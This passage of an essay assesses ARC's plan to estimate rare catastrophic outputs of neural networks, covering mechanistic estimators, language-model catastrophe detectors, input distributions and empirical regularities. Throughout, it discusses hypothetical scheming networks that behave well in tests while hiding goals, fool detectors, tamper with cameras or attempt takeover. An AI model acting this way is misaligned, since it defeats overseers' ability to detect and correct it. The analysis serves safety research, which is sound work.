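| The rule for what counts as "mechanistic" | Less than a page | Yes, but it doesn't settle hard cases | The estimator may trust a network for behaving well in tests |
| The definition of a catastrophe | A sentence, plus a neural network that applies it | Only the sentence | The estimate misses real catastrophes or counts harmless outputs |
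| The input distribution | A large set of examples, or a neural network that generates them | Only a small part | The estimate describes inputs the network won't receive |

The code and the rule should stay short no matter how large the network is. People can describe a catastrophe or a source of inputs in a sentence, but the estimator needs a description it can calculate with.

### The estimator and its rule

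The Alignment Research Center (ARC) can describe some of its estimators very briefly. One toy problem is to estimate how often a random direction in space lies on the chosen side of every one of several random planes, which is equivalent to estimating how often a one-layer ReLU network outputs all zeros. ARC's one-sentence summary of its solution in *Competing with sampling* is to build a polynomial approximation by considering one plane at a time. The code is more complicated, but a specialist could follow it.

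Nobody has an estimator for large trained networks, but ARC has sketched one approach. The explanation is a shorter program that quickly rebuilds the network. The estimator checks that the program does this, then analyses it as if it were a typical random program. A person could read the estimator's code and see what it leaves unchecked. The analysis of the shorter program is only supposed to work if no program much shorter than this one could do the same job, and ruling out every such program is far harder than running one.

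The rule for "mechanistic" is shorter than the code but harder to apply. In an example from Winer, every whole number up to 2^30 (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose a program checks 1,000 of these numbers and their scores add up to 40. A sampling estimator estimates the average score by dividing 40 by 1,000, while a mechanistic one divides it by 2^30, as in the earlier case of the hundred inputs. The two programs differ only in this divisor, and a reader has to know why it is there.

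*Competing with sampling* suggests, as a rough test, that an estimator is mechanistic if it avoids random sampling, but warns that this isn't entirely correct. Winer says the program may choose its 1,000 numbers at random, as long as it doesn't assume that the rest are like them. He also associates "mechanistic" with breaking a network into simple pieces that can't "conspire", because each piece is harmless alone and independent of the others. He suspects this property is much weaker than the one ARC wants.

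ARC says its opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide its research. That may be enough for a small team, but an outside auditor would have to ask the team about every hard case. Even working at ARC may not be enough to learn its thinking. Matolcsi, who worked there for 15 months, writes in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that he kept putting off writing an account of ARC's plans because he couldn't present them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and his colleague Mark Xu.

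### A catastrophe detector that nobody can read

A developer might define a catastrophe as "an output that helps somebody stage a coup". The estimator needs a program that can apply this definition to any output, and ARC suggests using a group of language models. People can read the instructions these models receive but not their parameters.

If the detector misses some type of catastrophe, the estimate doesn't cover that type. If it wrongly flags one harmless output in a billion, a perfect estimator would return about 10^-9 even for a perfectly safe network. So an estimate of 10^-18 is possible only if the detector almost never gives a false alarm on that network's outputs, and nobody could confirm that by sampling.

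The detector also has to work on a network that may be smarter than it is. According to Matolcsi, ARC thought a weaker, trusted model might keep up with a stronger one if given much longer to think. He points out that this assumes the trusted model stays trustworthy while many copies of it debate each other for a very long time.

The Alignment Research Center has a further plan for detectors that a network could fool:

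1. Build the detector C so well that the network M can fool it only by deliberately thinking about how to do so.
2. Find an explanation of why C usually stays silent on the training inputs.
3. Use the explanation to build an anomaly detector A, which fires when C stays silent for an unusual reason.
4. Train M to minimise the average of max{C(M(x)), A(x)}, so that it loses whenever either detector fires.

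If this worked, it would catch a network that fooled C. But the test for a catastrophe would then depend on A, which depends on a machine-found explanation. The question was supposed to be the part people could read, and it would now include an explanation they can't. People would also have to define an "unusual reason". Winer says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture and that he can't begin to explain how it would work.

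ARC can avoid some of this difficulty by asking what people would observe. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, someone replying on ARC's behalf says that the word "trying" would never appear in the system's outputs, so people couldn't ask it whether a network is trying to take over. They could instead ask how likely something would be to look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. The person replying expects this probability to spike when a takeover attempt begins.

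A person can understand that question without knowing anything about the network's internals. But the answer would be falsely reassuring if the network could take over in a way that an investigation would miss. Developers could instead ask what people would find if they shut down every AI system and investigated thoroughly. According to the reply, an answer to this would be very valuable but "still far from bulletproof".

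A critic in the same discussion thinks that detectors and specifications leave the hardest part of alignment unsolved. To judge whether an employee did what a manager wanted, you need to know the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, and how other people were affected. The critic argues that no fact inside a model can settle these questions. This is a strong objection to using ARC's methods to make AI systems do what people want in general, but a weaker objection to using them against catastrophes, because people can recognise a coup without agreeing on what makes a good employee.

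### Where the inputs come from

In a toy problem, "every bit is random" completely defines the inputs. A language model's inputs are whatever its users will type, and nobody has a formula for that, so someone has to collect examples. As Winer notes, you can't work out mechanistically how often people will ask for homework help rather than relationship advice.

ARC hopes to use the examples to learn about the inputs, then calculate what the network does with them. In Winer's simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown average. The estimator uses the examples to estimate the average, then calculates the network's expected output for a bell curve with that average. Its expected squared error with T examples is proportional to 1/T, as with sampling, but smaller by a constant factor.

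A person can easily read the assumption that a network's inputs follow a bell curve, but if it is wrong, estimates of rare failures can be far too low. Suppose a network fails whenever its input is more than six standard deviations above average. On a bell curve, this happens about once in a billion inputs. But suppose one input in a million comes from some other source and always causes a failure. The true failure rate is then about 1,000 times higher than the estimate, even if the explanation of the network is perfect. Checking 10,000 examples would probably not reveal the problem, because there is a 99% chance that none of them would come from the other source.

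Developers could instead use a generative network, which turns random numbers into realistic inputs. ARC describes one network that creates pictures of animals and a second that classifies them. An estimator can treat the pair as one larger network with random numbers as its input. This makes the question exact, but nobody can read the generator, and it may never produce some of the rare inputs that matter most.

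The explanation also has to cover the generator. Matolcsi says this only moves the problem, because somebody has to train the generator on real data. A commenter replied that explaining the generator should add only a small multiple of the computation used to train it. If so, the extra computation is manageable, but the two agreed that explaining a network that learned from real data would still be difficult.

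### Why "Obama" follows "Barack"

GPT-2 tends to follow "Barack" with "Obama". The reasons include an election, the economic conditions before it, and so on back to the Big Bang, but Matolcsi points out that these are outside the network. An explanation of GPT-2 has to take as given that the two words go together in its training data. He calls facts like this "empirical regularities".

Developers might observe in tests that a model behaves well when asked. If they let the explanation take this for granted, it would be useless for safety, because a network that was only pretending would also behave well in the tests. So someone has to decide which facts can be assumed without a reason.

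Demanding a reason for everything doesn't work either. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. Deriving both facts from gravity would seem to explain them better, but a search for such connections might rediscover Newton's physics before it got to anything about deception, and it could use far more computing than training did.

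When Matolcsi wrote, ARC had no fixed rule for what needed explaining. It hoped that a loss function, which scores explanations during the search, would reward explaining the most important facts. Ideally, the search would explain everything that could hide deception before its limited computing budget ran out. Matolcsi calls the problem of choosing what to explain within that budget "capacity allocation". He thought ARC had to solve it to explain anything interesting, and that nobody knew how.

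### Copying what training does

One reply in the discussion of Matolcsi's post is that training already solves a similar problem. A language model doesn't have enough parameters to memorise that apples fall, pears fall and so on for every object, so it learns something more general. But it still memorises that "Obama" follows "Barack". Nobody has to specify which facts to memorise, because gradient descent determines this by lowering the loss.

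The search for explanations could make only the assumptions built into training. A deceptive network behaves well because it has worked out that this serves its goals, so such a search should have to explain the good behaviour rather than assume it.

Matolcsi wasn't convinced. He wasn't surprised that training divides up a network's capacity well, because it favours simple networks that fit the data. But this doesn't necessarily eliminate scheming, where a network hides its real goals. The search for explanations has a harder task, because it has to explain any scheming reliably, even though scheming doesn't improve the network's performance, and avoid wasting effort on other things that don't affect performance. He didn't see what loss function could do both.

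His rejoinder is strong. Training rewards a network for doing well on the training examples, and a plan that the network never carries out during training has almost no effect on how well it does. A search that copied training's priorities would therefore put little weight on explaining the plan.

Winer's answer concerns the data rather than the search. He lets ARC learn about the world from samples because nobody has optimised nature to fool us. By that reasoning, the explanation could take "Obama" for granted but not the model's good behaviour. This is a sensible way to draw the line, but the data isn't always safe to trust. Besides the poisoned data that Winer mentions, some of it may come from other AI systems or from users who are trying to make the network fail.

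### ARC's concession and its newer answer

In the same discussion, an ARC researcher suggested that ARC could first develop a formal framework for explaining neural networks, which would probably be useful for something. Matolcsi asked for a valuable use that didn't require solving the problem of empirical regularities. After talking to others, the researcher conceded that Matolcsi was "basically right" that any realistic use for alignment would require solving that problem, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

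The only exception they came up with was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on a formally defined distribution. They didn't find it compelling, partly because those restrictions would make the result less useful. Even then, the explanation might still depend on empirical regularities. But the researcher didn't think the problem was harder than finding formal explanations, and expected it to become more concrete once ARC had found some.

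In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC posted a much bolder answer. ARC used to think that explanations might have to accept some facts about calculations without explanation, such as "a queen is worth nine pawns". It now wants to explain everything that follows from calculation alone, so only facts about the unknown source of the inputs can go unexplained. For example, an estimator should be able to predict how much less likely a chess network is to beat a given opponent after losing its queen, and its prediction should be more accurate than an estimate from playing a number of games.

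According to the answer, explanations also no longer seem to need capacity allocation. One explanation, roughly as large as the network, would describe all the structure the network learned. The estimator would handle the remaining unstructured detail by running longer. A very specific question might need extra advice, about as long as the question itself.

This would remove Matolcsi's worry that the search might skip the scheming, because the search would no longer determine what gets explained. But it would do so by making the task even more ambitious, as acknowledged in the answer, and ARC can't yet explain even its tiny AlgZoo models.

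ARC would prefer simple facts about the data. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a language model, whereas "Model M always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as M itself, because stating it requires describing M. The second claim could be a fact about the data if something had removed every input on which M would misbehave, but no sensible learning system would adopt such a complicated theory. So ARC wouldn't need to draw an exact line between acceptable and unacceptable facts.

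This is much better than relying on a loss function nobody can describe. But it doesn't settle which facts about the world to learn, and ARC admits that this choice is a form of capacity allocation. ARC wants to learn roughly the same facts as the network. It expects that learning everything needed to predict the network's loss would cover at least everything the network could have learned. But a fact that matters for only one input in a billion barely affects the loss, so the network and ARC's method might both miss it. The estimate could then be wrong about the real world even if the explanation captured everything in the network.

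Facts that depend on other people or AI systems are especially hard to explain. Matolcsi expects food in his local shop because competent employees have the job of stocking the shelves, even though he doesn't know how they get the food. But if an AI system guards a diamond, it isn't enough to explain the camera footage by saying that the system is competent and wants the cameras to show the diamond. That would be equally true if the system had tampered with the cameras, and the earlier explanation about the smiling face has the same flaw. The problem also arises if the system builds another AI to do the guarding. ARC says it can't promise that an aligned system will succeed in aligning the systems it builds.

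### Compared with understanding the network

For a chess network, mechanistic interpretability would aim to describe to people how the network chooses its moves. According to a reply in the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, ARC's explanation would instead let an estimator calculate how often the network would win from a given position and, if somebody supplied the rules of chess, how often it would attempt an illegal move. But no one could learn those rules from the explanation.

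ARC's approach should require much less reading than studying each network's mechanisms separately, with more to study in larger networks. People could read an estimator once and use it for every network with the same architecture. ARC doubts that existing interpretability methods can fully explain even the AlgZoo models. One commenter disagrees and claims to have calculated the exact accuracy of several of them from their weights, but the code is private.

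One big advantage of understanding the mechanisms is that people can discover problems they hadn't thought to ask about. The idea that an English-speaking user was really Russian appeared in the descriptions Anthropic's team was reading, so they didn't have to ask whether Claude thought so. An estimator would have given them a probability only if they had already defined the event.

Interpretability researchers also need to know what inputs a network will receive and which outputs would be catastrophic. But they can use their judgement for some of this, since a person who finds a plan for a coup inside a network can see that it's bad without a formal definition. ARC, however, needs a definition that a program can apply to every output. A developer could use interpretability to find out which dangers to ask about, and ARC's methods to estimate how likely they are.
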